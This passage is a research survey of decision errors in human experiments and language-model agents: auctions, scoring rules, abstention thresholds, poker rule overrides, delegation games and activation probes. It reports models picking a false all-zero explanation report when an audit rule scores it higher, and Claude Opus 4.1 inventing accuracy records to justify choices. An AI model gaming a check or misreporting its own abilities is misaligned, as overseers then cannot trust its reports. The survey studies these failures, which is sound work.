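James Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) tried to separate generosity from confusion about incentives. Five players each received 60 tokens. A token paid one unit to a player who kept it, or half a unit to each of the five players, including the giver, if put into a common pool. Giving a token therefore raised the group's total earnings by 1.5 units but cost the giver half a unit. A selfish player who understood this would give nothing, yet people in such games usually give a good deal. Andreoni paid some subjects according to their rank within the group instead of their earnings.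 One player can rise in rank only if another falls, so giving no longer helped the group and still hurt the giver. Subjects who still gave were probably confused. Another condition showed players their ranks but paid them normally, to check whether thinking about rank changed behavior by itself. Andreoni estimated that about 75% of subjects cooperated, and that roughly half of these were confused about the incentives while the other half understood them and gave out of some form of kindness.

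Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from gambles to test prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat risk. According to the theory, people overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, do the opposite with losses, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

Subjects in the experiment put a price on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box picked at random, while the "mirror" version paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror has no risk, so attitudes to risk can't justify pricing it at anything other than $22.50, and any other price is a mistake.

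In the main run, 184 people priced 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The pattern of overvaluing and undervaluing was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. Subjects who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of subjects showed them in lotteries alone, as a theory of risk preferences would predict. The results changed little when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, which made the sums much easier. Oprea concludes that people avoid the effort of working out what a divided-up payment is worth and use rough shortcuts instead. This explanation is broader than misunderstanding the rules, because a person can know exactly how a mirror pays and still price it by a shortcut.

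Subjects may not have known how a mirror pays. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75% of subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining 25%, the median price of a mirror was its true value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory. One of the critics adds on Data Colada, a research methods blog, that 21% of subjects priced a better prospect below a worse one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

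Careless answers would also produce the disputed pattern. Someone who picks prices at random between $0 and $25 averages $12.50, which is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50. The same person would misprice lotteries in the same way, so carelessness could also explain the correlation between mirror and lottery pricing.

Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were there to train subjects, whose error rate fell sharply as they received corrections. Among subjects who made no errors on these questions, the average mirror price still deviated from the true value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation with lotteries remained about as strong. The critics' result depends on using medians. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because most of the careful subjects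 priced a typical mirror correctly and those who didn't tended to miss in the same direction. But prices near the ends of a scale have more room for error toward the middle, so the direction of the misses is weak evidence for a shared shortcut.

Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers push the result toward an even split. But the evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Data Colada describes one by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not in mirrors.

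### Patterns that survive understanding

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding separately for each choice. Its main experiment had 999 subjects. In a typical risky task, a subject chose between a certain sum of money and a chance of winning $30. The certain sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the certain sum 50% of the time. In some conditions, subjects had to fill in the odds and prizes of both options just before choosing.

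Subjects made errors in 11% of these tables for risky tasks. They took the certain sum 75% of the time when the table was correct and 67% of the time when it contained an error. If misunderstanding had caused the caution, the people who understood the task should have been less cautious, but they were more cautious.

The researchers also replaced each gamble with a certain payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30, so that one option was plainly worth more. Subjects who filled in the table correctly chose the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made an error. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from subjects who had written down both payments correctly. In 68% of these cases where only one option needed calculating, subjects chose the other option, perhaps because they didn't trust their own arithmetic.

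When subjects filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they took the plain sum in 76% of the risky tasks and 64% of the riskless ones. This resembles Oprea's result, and by the same reasoning it would be evidence that caution is a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues attribute much of the resemblance to subjects who mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. Among people who recognized that a task carried no risk, the bias toward the plain sum shrank sharply, while caution in the risky tasks persisted. A control task for an AI agent could produce similarly misleading evidence if it resembles the original so closely that the agent doesn't notice the difference.

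Stated confidence didn't identify the mistakes either. After each choice, subjects rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They took the certain sum in 43% of the choices they rated below 50 and in 78% of the others. Many subjects gave a low rating because the gamble they had chosen might not pay off, not because they doubted the choice. A researcher who treated low confidence as a sign of error would therefore mistake risk-taking for error. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, which responds to this part of the work, quotes a quiz item that tests whether subjects can tell confidence in a choice from confidence in its outcome. An AI agent could also confuse the two, and report its chance of success when asked whether it had made the right decision.

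### Rules that language models play badly

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure closely resembles the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A rival's bid replaces the random draw, and the best bid is again exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. In *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid against each other in groups of three. The models often failed to make the best bid. They did better when the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in, although the best strategy leads to practically the same winner and price in both formats.

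The researchers found a similar contrast in a school-choice problem with four students and four schools. Under the rule they used, a student can never gain by misreporting which schools they prefer. The models often misreported when they had to submit a complete ranking, but played almost perfectly when they answered questions about one school at a time. The near-perfect play is less impressive than it sounds, because each question included the student's own preferences and asked only whether a given school was the favorite among those left, so a model could find the answer by reading the list.

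The more informative tests kept the rules and payoffs fixed and changed only how the prompt explained them. Describing what would happen in each possible outcome, without revealing the best strategy, substantially improved play for every model in both settings. So did explaining why honesty is safe, for example by pointing out that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. Play consistently got worse when prompts told the models to think about what rivals believed or, in the school problem, to plan ahead. Longer prompts or extra reasoning therefore can't fully explain the gains.

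The models bid better once the consequences were explained, which suggests that they hadn't grasped what their bids would lead to. If they had bid badly because they liked winning for its own sake, the explanation shouldn't have changed their bids much. The improvement doesn't show whether they misread the rule or understood it but failed to work out what it implied, and explaining why honesty is safe comes close to giving away the answer. Zhu and colleagues chose models weak enough to make these mistakes and expect frontier models to master such auctions soon, so the study is better evidence about why models fail than about how often current ones do.

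*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in more recent models. In the study, a model rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of a question influenced its answer. A checker replaces one part several times, records the share of replacements that change the answer, and deducts the squared difference between that share and the model's rating.

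Suppose that replacing one part of the question alters the answer half the time. With three replacements, the measured share of changed answers can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average when the checker tests that part. If the checker tests parts in proportion to their ratings, a part rated 0 is never tested and loses nothing, so the model scores best by reporting that nothing influenced its answer. If the checker's choice of parts doesn't depend on the ratings, a rating of 0 loses 0.333 points on average when tested, and the honest rating scores best.

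Zhang and colleagues described one of these audit rules to five Qwen and DeepSeek models and had them pick from a menu of ready-made reports. When the menu showed each report's expected score, the models nearly always picked the all-zero report under the proportional rule and the honest one under the independent rule. When they had only the rule's description, they picked the honest report far less often, and their choices varied much less with the rule.

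The models clearly responded to the scores when they could see them, and they reported falsely when that scored higher. Their weaker response to the description alone therefore doesn't mean that they were indifferent to the payoffs or committed to honesty. They failed somewhere between reading the rule and working out what each report was worth. The table of scores both interpreted the rule and did the arithmetic for them, so the comparison doesn't show which step they had trouble with. Giving the models the correct formula without its results would leave them only the arithmetic.

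### A penalty that competes with training

An agent can understand a penalty and still give it little weight if its training rewarded the opposite behavior. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which predates the work on scoring rules discussed above. Most benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, even when the model isn't sure which answers the grader will accept.

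If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess the rest correctly one time in ten, the one that declines when it doesn't know scores 60 and the one that guesses scores 64. A developer who selects models by this score will keep the guesser. With a penalty of 4 for each error, the guesser would score 64 − 36 × 4 = −80. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who guess on exams. People learn outside school that confident errors can have bad consequences, but models are mostly evaluated with exams.

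This argument shows that the usual grading rewards guessing. To find out how much of a particular model's guessing comes from that grading, researchers would have to compare models trained under different scoring rules. The argument also helps explain why Wu and colleagues raised the average score by only 0.07 points when they told models about the payoffs, since a sentence in the prompt may not outweigh a habit that training rewarded many times.

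Whether such a habit counts as misunderstanding depends on what training left behind. The agent might still assume that errors are free. It might take in the stated penalty but give it only a fifth of its weight, treating a penalty of 4 as 0.8. Or it might have come to value the attempt itself, like the attempt-seeking agent, for which an attempt is worth an extra 2 points. All three attempt the task in the running example, even when told that their chance is exactly 50%. Different payoffs and odds can separate them:

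| Stated chance and payoffs | Assumes errors are free | Gives the penalty a fifth of its weight | Values an attempt at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, penalty 4 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| 50%, penalty 4, declining pays 0.6 | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| 50%, penalty 6 | Acts | Declines | Declines |
| 0%, penalty 1 | Indifferent | Declines | Acts |

Rewarding the agent for declining leads all three kinds of agent to decline, so it can't be used to distinguish a misunderstanding from a preference. Raising the penalty identifies the agent that ignores penalties altogether. The hopeless task separates the other two, because only an agent that values the attempt itself would make one at a certain loss of one point.

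An agent may discount the penalty because its training gave it reason to doubt that the grader will deduct the points. That doubt is a false belief about the task, and seeing the points come off should change the agent's behavior. An agent that already expects the deduction and acts anyway has not misunderstood the penalty. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models saw their losses, and some began to decline more often. But each loss was also evidence about the model's ability, so these models could have been responding to that evidence or to learning that the penalty was real. If the odds were known, a loss would give no information about ability, and a model that became more careful would most likely have learned that the penalty was real.

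## The view that agents fail to calculate or to apply the result

An agent that knows its chances and understands the payoffs can still lose points, because it also has to combine the two and act on the result. On this view, agents make many of their bad decisions by failing at one of these last two steps.

An agent can calculate its expected payoff incorrectly, like the miscalculating agent, or calculate it correctly and act against the result, like the overriding agent. It can also skip the calculation, and might write instead that the question is hard, that errors are heavily penalized, and that its answer still seems sound enough to give. All of this may be true, but one line of arithmetic would have shown that declining had the higher expected payoff.

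An agent that skips the calculation needs something to make it calculate, such as a separate prompt. To find out whether an agent miscalculated, skipped the calculation or overrode the result, researchers usually read what it wrote before deciding. This evidence is limited because an agent may calculate without writing anything down, or write down a calculation that has no effect on its choice.

### Models that can do the sum but rarely do it

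Wu and colleagues found that telling models the payoffs barely raised their scores on science questions. The models might have been unable to calculate an expected value, or they might have been able to but not done it. To find out which, the researchers read 100 sampled responses. Only 4 contained an expected-value calculation, and all 4 calculations were correct. The other 96 weighed the risk informally, which can make an agent too cautious as well as too bold. In one response, a model put its confidence at 95%, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, and wrote that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. The expected value of answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55, so answering was the better choice.

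The researchers then replaced the science questions with a "pure gamble" that had the same payoffs. The model could open one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize, or walk away. The gamble works as a known-odds control because its description makes clear that the chance of finding the prize is 1 in 4. This time, 95 of 100 sampled responses contained an expected-value calculation, and the models refused nearly every bad bet. They clearly knew how to weigh a bet, but they rarely did so when they also had a science question to answer.

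Arithmetic errors are rare in these results and more likely in longer procedures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct algorithm for a problem but fail to follow it when they have to solve the problem themselves. Running the algorithm in an outside program avoids this failure. Weighing one reward against one penalty takes a single line of calculation, so a model has far less opportunity to make a mistake.

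However, the difference in refusals between questions and boxes at a penalty of 4 could come from overconfidence as well as from skipped calculations. Opening a box is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 4 = −2.75 points, so walking away is right. A model that is 95% sure of its science answer expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points by giving it. That model would refuse the box and answer the question even if it did every calculation correctly.

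### Payoffs that never justify an answer

One set of payoffs in the experiment avoids this problem. A right answer earned nothing, a wrong one cost 1 point, and refusing earned nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p × 0 − (1 − p) × 1 = −(1 − p).

This is negative for every p below 1 and zero at p = 1, so even an overconfident model should refuse unless it is completely certain. Yet GPT-4o refused only 7% of the science questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 42%. On a gamble with the same payoffs, the three models refused between 93% and 99% of the time.

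Overconfidence therefore explains these answers poorly. So does an inability to understand such payoffs, since the same models handled them well when the choice was about boxes. The evidence, including the 4 calculations in 100 responses, fits the view that the models usually did not calculate the payoffs. But a model that values making an attempt could behave the same way. Training rewards models for answering questions, not for opening boxes, so such a model might refuse the gamble with boxes and still answer the question.

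Having the model do the calculation before it decides would help separate these explanations. A model that had merely skipped the calculation should then refuse, while an attempt-seeking model should still answer.

### Asking for one step at a time

Wu and colleagues did something close to this with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, which puts the threshold at 8/9, or about 89%. They split the task into three prompts. The model first answered the question with no payoffs in the prompt. It then received its own answer and gave its confidence. Finally, it received the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and decided whether to submit. The average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 it would have scored by refusing every question.

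Listing the same three steps in a single prompt achieved almost nothing, with an average of −3.43. Under that prompt, the models calculated an expected value in only 9% of their responses, compared with 50% when each step had its own prompt. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Score when told the payoffs | Score with separate prompts | Responses with an expected-value calculation (separate prompts) |
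|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.21 | −0.05 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.50 | −0.41 | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.27 | −0.97 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −3.62 | −1.18 | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.72 | −2.13 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −4.51 | −3.13 | 16% |

The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit the explanation that agents skip the sum. When the prompt asked only for the decision, both models did the sum nearly every time and avoided most of the loss. GPT-4o was right on about half of the questions, so its score of −0.05 almost certainly means that it declined most of them. It would not have done so if it had a strong preference for answering.

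GPT-4o mini fits this explanation less well. It gained 3.3 points while calculating in only 10% of its responses, so considering the decision by itself must have made it more cautious. Gemini 1.5 Pro calculated far more often and gained only 0.6 points. The separate prompts also changed how the models estimated their confidence, so it is hard to say how much of any gain came from the calculation.

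GPT-4o's score with a penalty of 4 suggests that overconfidence can still cause losses when a model calculates correctly and applies the result. The separate prompts raised that score only from −1.41 to −1.12, although they had nearly eliminated the loss at a penalty of 8. The likely reason is that GPT-4o was typically about 80% to 85% confident in its answers. A model that is 85% confident calculates 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 8 = −0.35 at the higher penalty and declines. At the lower penalty, it calculates 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25 and answers. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the 85% estimate is inflated. Fixing the application failure doesn't fix this overconfidence, which lowers the score only when it raises the estimate above the threshold for answering.

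All six models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how common the fault is now. Wu and colleagues also tried two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Separate prompts still helped, and with a penalty of 8, o3-mini went from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning can close this kind of gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an outside tool after correctly judging that a task needs one. For the standard version of Qwen3-235B, correct judgment with wrong action was 43 percentage points more common than the reverse. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2 points. These are net differences, so failures in the two directions could partly cancel out, but such a large drop makes it likely that the reasoning version acted on its judgments far more often.

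### Applying the rule from outside

RiskEval, a test that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, measures the loss from application failures without relying on the model's written reasoning. It gave ten models questions from the extremely hard Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a graduate-level science set and a school mathematics set. The prompt stated a penalty between 0.1 and 100 for a wrong answer, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%. The models declined nearly the same share of questions across this range. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they weren't justifying their answers by reporting higher confidence as the penalty rose.

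The researchers then had an outside program make each decision by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The improvement shows how much the model lost by not applying the threshold itself. Because the program uses only what the model reported, the comparison avoids a problem that Deb and Krishnan describe, in which a benchmark with extra information doesn't separate what an agent didn't know from what it failed to act on.

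The rule is now applied without error, so any remaining loss must come from the stated confidence. To compare results across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided every score by 1 + L, where L is the penalty. On this scale, an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p minus the threshold, and declining scores 0. The table gives results for the HLE questions with penalties of 10 and above. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate within groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

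| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from its own decisions | Score with the outside rule | Recovered by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.577 |
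| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0.421 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, applying the rule recovers 0.347, and at least 0.169 of the loss remains because of inaccurate confidence. The 0.169 is a minimum because a model with accurate confidence could always score 0 by declining every question, and would score more if it could pick out the few it was nearly sure to get right. For GPT-5-nano, applying the rule recovers 0.685 and leaves 0.004. By this measure, about two thirds of Gemini's loss and practically all of GPT-5-nano's came from failing to apply the rule.

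GPT-5-nano had a tiny remainder even though its calibration error was 48 percentage points. It stated 51% confidence on average, and the threshold was always above 90%, so the rule declined practically every question. A program that ignored the model's confidence and declined every question would have done just as well. Gemini's calibration error was nearly the same, but its confidence was high enough to clear many of the thresholds, so the error did much more harm. The remainder measures how much harm bad confidence does at a particular threshold, which can be very different from how bad the confidence is.

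The calibration errors on HLE count against Wang and colleagues' claim that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to turn it into a policy. The ten models' errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 on this benchmark, where the losses are largest. If a model states 90% confidence and succeeds 10% of the time, for example, its stated confidence is not a useful measure of its uncertainty.

The results on graduate-level science questions support their argument much better. With penalties of 10 and above, the calibration error was only 7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 9 points for GPT-5-mini. Both models still lost points when they made their own decisions, scoring −0.063 and −0.181, and the outside rule raised each to +0.007. These two models had usable estimates but answered questions they should have declined based on those estimates.

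The rule can also do harm when a model's stated confidence is too low. On the school mathematics questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% but was right about 97% of the time. Averaged over all penalties, its own decisions earned 0.434, and the rule lowered this to 0.425 by declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. An agent may therefore sometimes do better by ignoring its stated confidence.

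### How much of the failure comes from the wording

RiskEval's prompt may have discouraged models from abstaining. It mentioned that abstaining scored 0, but then told the model to "provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to answer. A second version of the prompt told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. It made little difference, but it still asked for a best answer. Some of what looks like a failure to apply the rule might therefore be models following another instruction.

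Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more as that credit rose, so the near-total lack of response to the stakes in RiskEval doesn't extend to every model and every prompt. But they still abstained too little, and with credits equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

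Kalai and colleagues describe these low scores as strong overconfidence. The scores don't establish that, because a model with accurate confidence estimates that ignored the threshold would also have answered too often and lost points. We would need the models' confidence on the same questions to separate the loss due to overconfidence from the loss due to ignoring the threshold, as RiskEval does.

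Moon used the same scoring rule with small open models and tried several wordings at a threshold of 75%. The models abstained 9% of the time when the prompt included an added line asking for a short reply, and 55% of the time when the added line permitted abstaining without giving any threshold. These changes carry no information about the payoffs, so a model applying the rule shouldn't have reacted to them so strongly.

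Moon also found a sign of failure that doesn't depend on knowing how confident the model is. An agent that compares a fixed estimate with the threshold can't decline a question at a threshold of 50% and answer it at 90%, because an estimate too low for the first is also too low for the second. The models were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one was on 40%. Their estimates might have shifted with the stated threshold, or some decisions might have been partly random, but in either case they weren't applying the threshold rule properly.

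Moon supplied the probability so that the models didn't have to estimate it. Each model was shown its own answer to a question, told the answer's chance of being right (for example, 70%), and asked whether to give it. At 70%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. Moon scored the response to the threshold so that a model that followed the rule perfectly would get 1 and a model that ignored the threshold would get 0. Twelve versions of small models averaged 0.04.

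When Moon removed the question and the answer and kept only the probabilities and the rule, the average rose to 0.18. For the three versions of one model, Tulu 3, it rose from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. This resembles the contrast between science questions and boxes in the older experiment, but a difference in odds can't explain it because the odds are now the same in both conditions. However, Tulu 3 gave its own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, which could have reintroduced some overconfidence. The OLMo 3 models relied almost entirely on the supplied probability and still responded too little to the threshold, so a failure to apply the rule is more likely in their case.

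A known-odds control can show that an agent is able to apply a rule, but not that it will apply the rule to its own estimates. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two somewhat larger models, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the same test, which supplied the odds. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

Some models compare their confidence with the threshold, as the rule requires, but weigh the two incorrectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the correct weight. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model needed about 15 points more confidence to remain equally willing to answer.

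Training a model to follow thresholds may teach it responses to particular prompts instead of the rule. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer more questions at lower thresholds (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%). But when the prompt also asked for a reply of only a few words, this model answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. A request for brevity shouldn't have had this effect if the model had learned to compare its confidence with the threshold.

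### Overriding a rule at the poker table

None of these experiments shows a model reaching the correct result and then deciding against it. To observe that, researchers need to be able to check each step of the decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other and write down the steps before every move.

Poker players face a decision threshold whenever they must pay to stay in a hand. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, a player with a chance p of winning can expect to gain p × 50 − (1 − p) × 10 chips. This is positive when p is above 10/60, or 16.7%, which players call the pot odds. The prompt told the models to fold if their chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in. Before each move,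 the model wrote its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, this rule and its decision on separate lines. A simulation of 500 deals gave an independent estimate of the chance of winning.

In Wang's poker study, Claude Haiku 4.5's moves matched what the rule prescribed for the simulated chances 62% of the time. The study sorts 653 of the mismatches by cause. In 38%, the model's estimate of its chance was more than 15 percentage points off. In 33%, the estimate was reasonable and the model had stated the rule correctly, but its decision contradicted them. The remaining 29% were close calls. Bad estimates and failures to apply the rule were about equally common, even with the same model and rule throughout.

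In one hand, the model estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule it had just written required a raise above 21.7%, but it called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Of the 218 decisions that contradicted the model's own rule, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. Poor arithmetic would most likely have produced errors in both directions. The model's estimate exceeded the threshold for raising by an average of 19 percentage points, so it wasn't simply misjudging close comparisons.

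The 99.5% figure is less striking if the rule seldom called for a fold, because any departure from "raise" is more cautious and the rule set a low bar for raising. The rule is also a crude way to play poker because it ignores what opponents can infer from a raise and how they may respond, so the model might have had good reason to call with its 42% hand. The study therefore shows that the model overrode a rule it had just written down, but not that doing so made its play worse.

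When the model was told to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand, these contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and the share of moves that matched the rule rose from 61% to 69%. The model was evidently able to follow the rule more often than it had been. A similar instruction had almost no effect in RiskEval, perhaps because it told models to use their confidence without giving them a rule for doing so. In poker, stating the rule without asking for written steps didn't reliably help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the rule 55% of the time when the prompt included it and 53% when it didn't, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with the rule than without it.

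DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, overrode the rule much less often. Overrides made up 8% of its classified errors, while just over half of the errors came from bad estimates of its chances. These figures cover the 62% of its responses that included all the required lines, compared with 95% for Claude, but the missing responses are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Both models lose at the same game, but a developer would want to improve DeepSeek-Reasoner's estimates and Claude's decisions.

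The overrides in poker also went in the opposite direction from the running example, since a model with Claude's habit would be more likely to decline. In 64% of the cases where their rationale was correct, models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* still chose the best option they had already tried, which is also a preference for the familiar. These experiments show that models override their own conclusions, but they provide little evidence that overriding is why agents attempt tasks they should decline.

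Overrides are hard to count accurately. The poker study also checked whether models carried out the decisions they announced. When a program inferred the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the model's reasoning, Claude appeared to contradict itself 26% of the time and Gemini 22%. When the program used a line on which the model had explicitly stated its decision, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The models had mentioned several possible moves in their reasoning, and the program had often picked the wrong one.

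With the explicit line, nearly all the real contradictions were between the model's numbers and its announced decision, rather than between the announcement and the move. Okcu and colleagues found a compatible result with agents that navigate simple maps through text. When they moved the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and made the model choose at once, its choice followed the transplanted reasoning. If written reasoning leads a model to its final choice in this way, an override has to occur before the reasoning ends, as the remark about "marginal strength" did.

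## The view that stated confidence is not what drives the decision

The decoupled agent in the running example correctly reports a 50% chance of success but acts as if it were 90%. On this view, real agents do something similar. A reported probability is another output, which the agent may produce separately from its decision.

A language model generates a confidence number like any other text, without having to consult an internal measure of its confidence, and its training text is full of people saying how sure they are. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that a model can therefore give convincing answers about itself by imitating such text. Later training may also shape confidence reports and decisions differently, for example by rewarding modest language in reports and helpfulness in decisions.

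The view combines three claims that need different evidence. A confidence report may leave out information that the agent uses when it decides. It may measure something other than the chance of being right, such as the agent's readiness to stand by its answer. Or it may have no effect on the action, so that the agent would have made the same choice if it had reported a different number. This third claim is separate from the first two, because an incomplete report can still influence a decision and an accurate one can have no influence.

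### Choices that reflect more than the report

Ackerman inferred models' confidence from their choices instead of asking them about it. The method borrows from animal tests of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. Animals can't report their confidence but can opt out of a hard trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and is told which ones a teammate got right. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's total correct answers. A correct answer is worth the same whoever gives it, so the decision threshold is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

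The models had already answered the same questions in an ordinary test. Ackerman checked whether they kept the questions they had got right and delegated the others, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many of the 17 models did so to some extent, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' decisions correlated more strongly with their uncertainty in the ordinary test, measured by how widely they had spread their probability over the answer options. The highest correlation with uncertainty was nearly 0.5.

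Ackerman then asked the models directly how confident they were that they would get each question right. Compared with the choices in the game, these reports depended more on visible signs of difficulty and, in most cases, less on the model's own earlier uncertainty. This is good evidence that reports leave out information that affects choices.

However, part of the advantage may come from the game's format. The option to delegate competed directly with the possible answers for the model's next word, so a model with no clear favorite among the answers might delegate without assessing its confidence. In a stricter version, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The link with earlier uncertainty weakened but generally remained.

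The choices were also an imperfect measure of confidence. Nearly 30% of the visible features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Some models also hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had answered all 50 earlier questions correctly. Unless they doubted that this record would continue, no level of confidence in their own answers could justify answering. OpenAI's models leaned toward answering in all but one of 16 tests, a tendency Ackerman attributes to habits from training.

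An earlier report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, distinguishes how readily a model delegates from its access to its own confidence. Grok 3 delegated far too often, but its choices still followed what it knew on all four sets of questions. A model can therefore have a useful internal signal of confidence but apply a poor threshold to it when deciding whether to delegate.

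When the prompt left room for explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 justified some of its choices with an invented record of its own accuracy. The prompt didn't include how many of its answers were correct, yet it claimed 22% in one response, where it delegated, and 64% in others, where it answered. It may have made up the figures to suit its decisions or based its decisions on the figures, but in either case the figures weren't evidence of its ability.

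### Reading a belief from a model's activations

If reports leave information out, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text it processes. They can use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact from these numbers. Researchers run the language model on many cases where they know the fact, record the activations, then fit the probe to some of the cases and test it on the rest, without changing the language model. If the probe predicts the fact well in the test cases, the activations contain information about it in a form the probe can extract.

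Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose action A or B at the same time. The model is given the payoffs and the history of moves but has to infer how often its opponent tends to play each action. The researchers applied a probe to the model's activations just before it moved and, in a separate prompt, asked the model for the same hidden fact. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons across the three games.

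They then worked out which action would have been best if the probe's estimate were right. Choosing that action would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of 1,000 games. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use, so a successful probe does not show that the models knew what their opponents would do and ignored it. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, u and v, that both record how often the opponent has played A. If the model chooses its move from v alone, a probe can read this frequency perfectly from u, even though changing u has no effect on the move. The model might also use neither number, and the activations might contain them only because the history is in the prompt.

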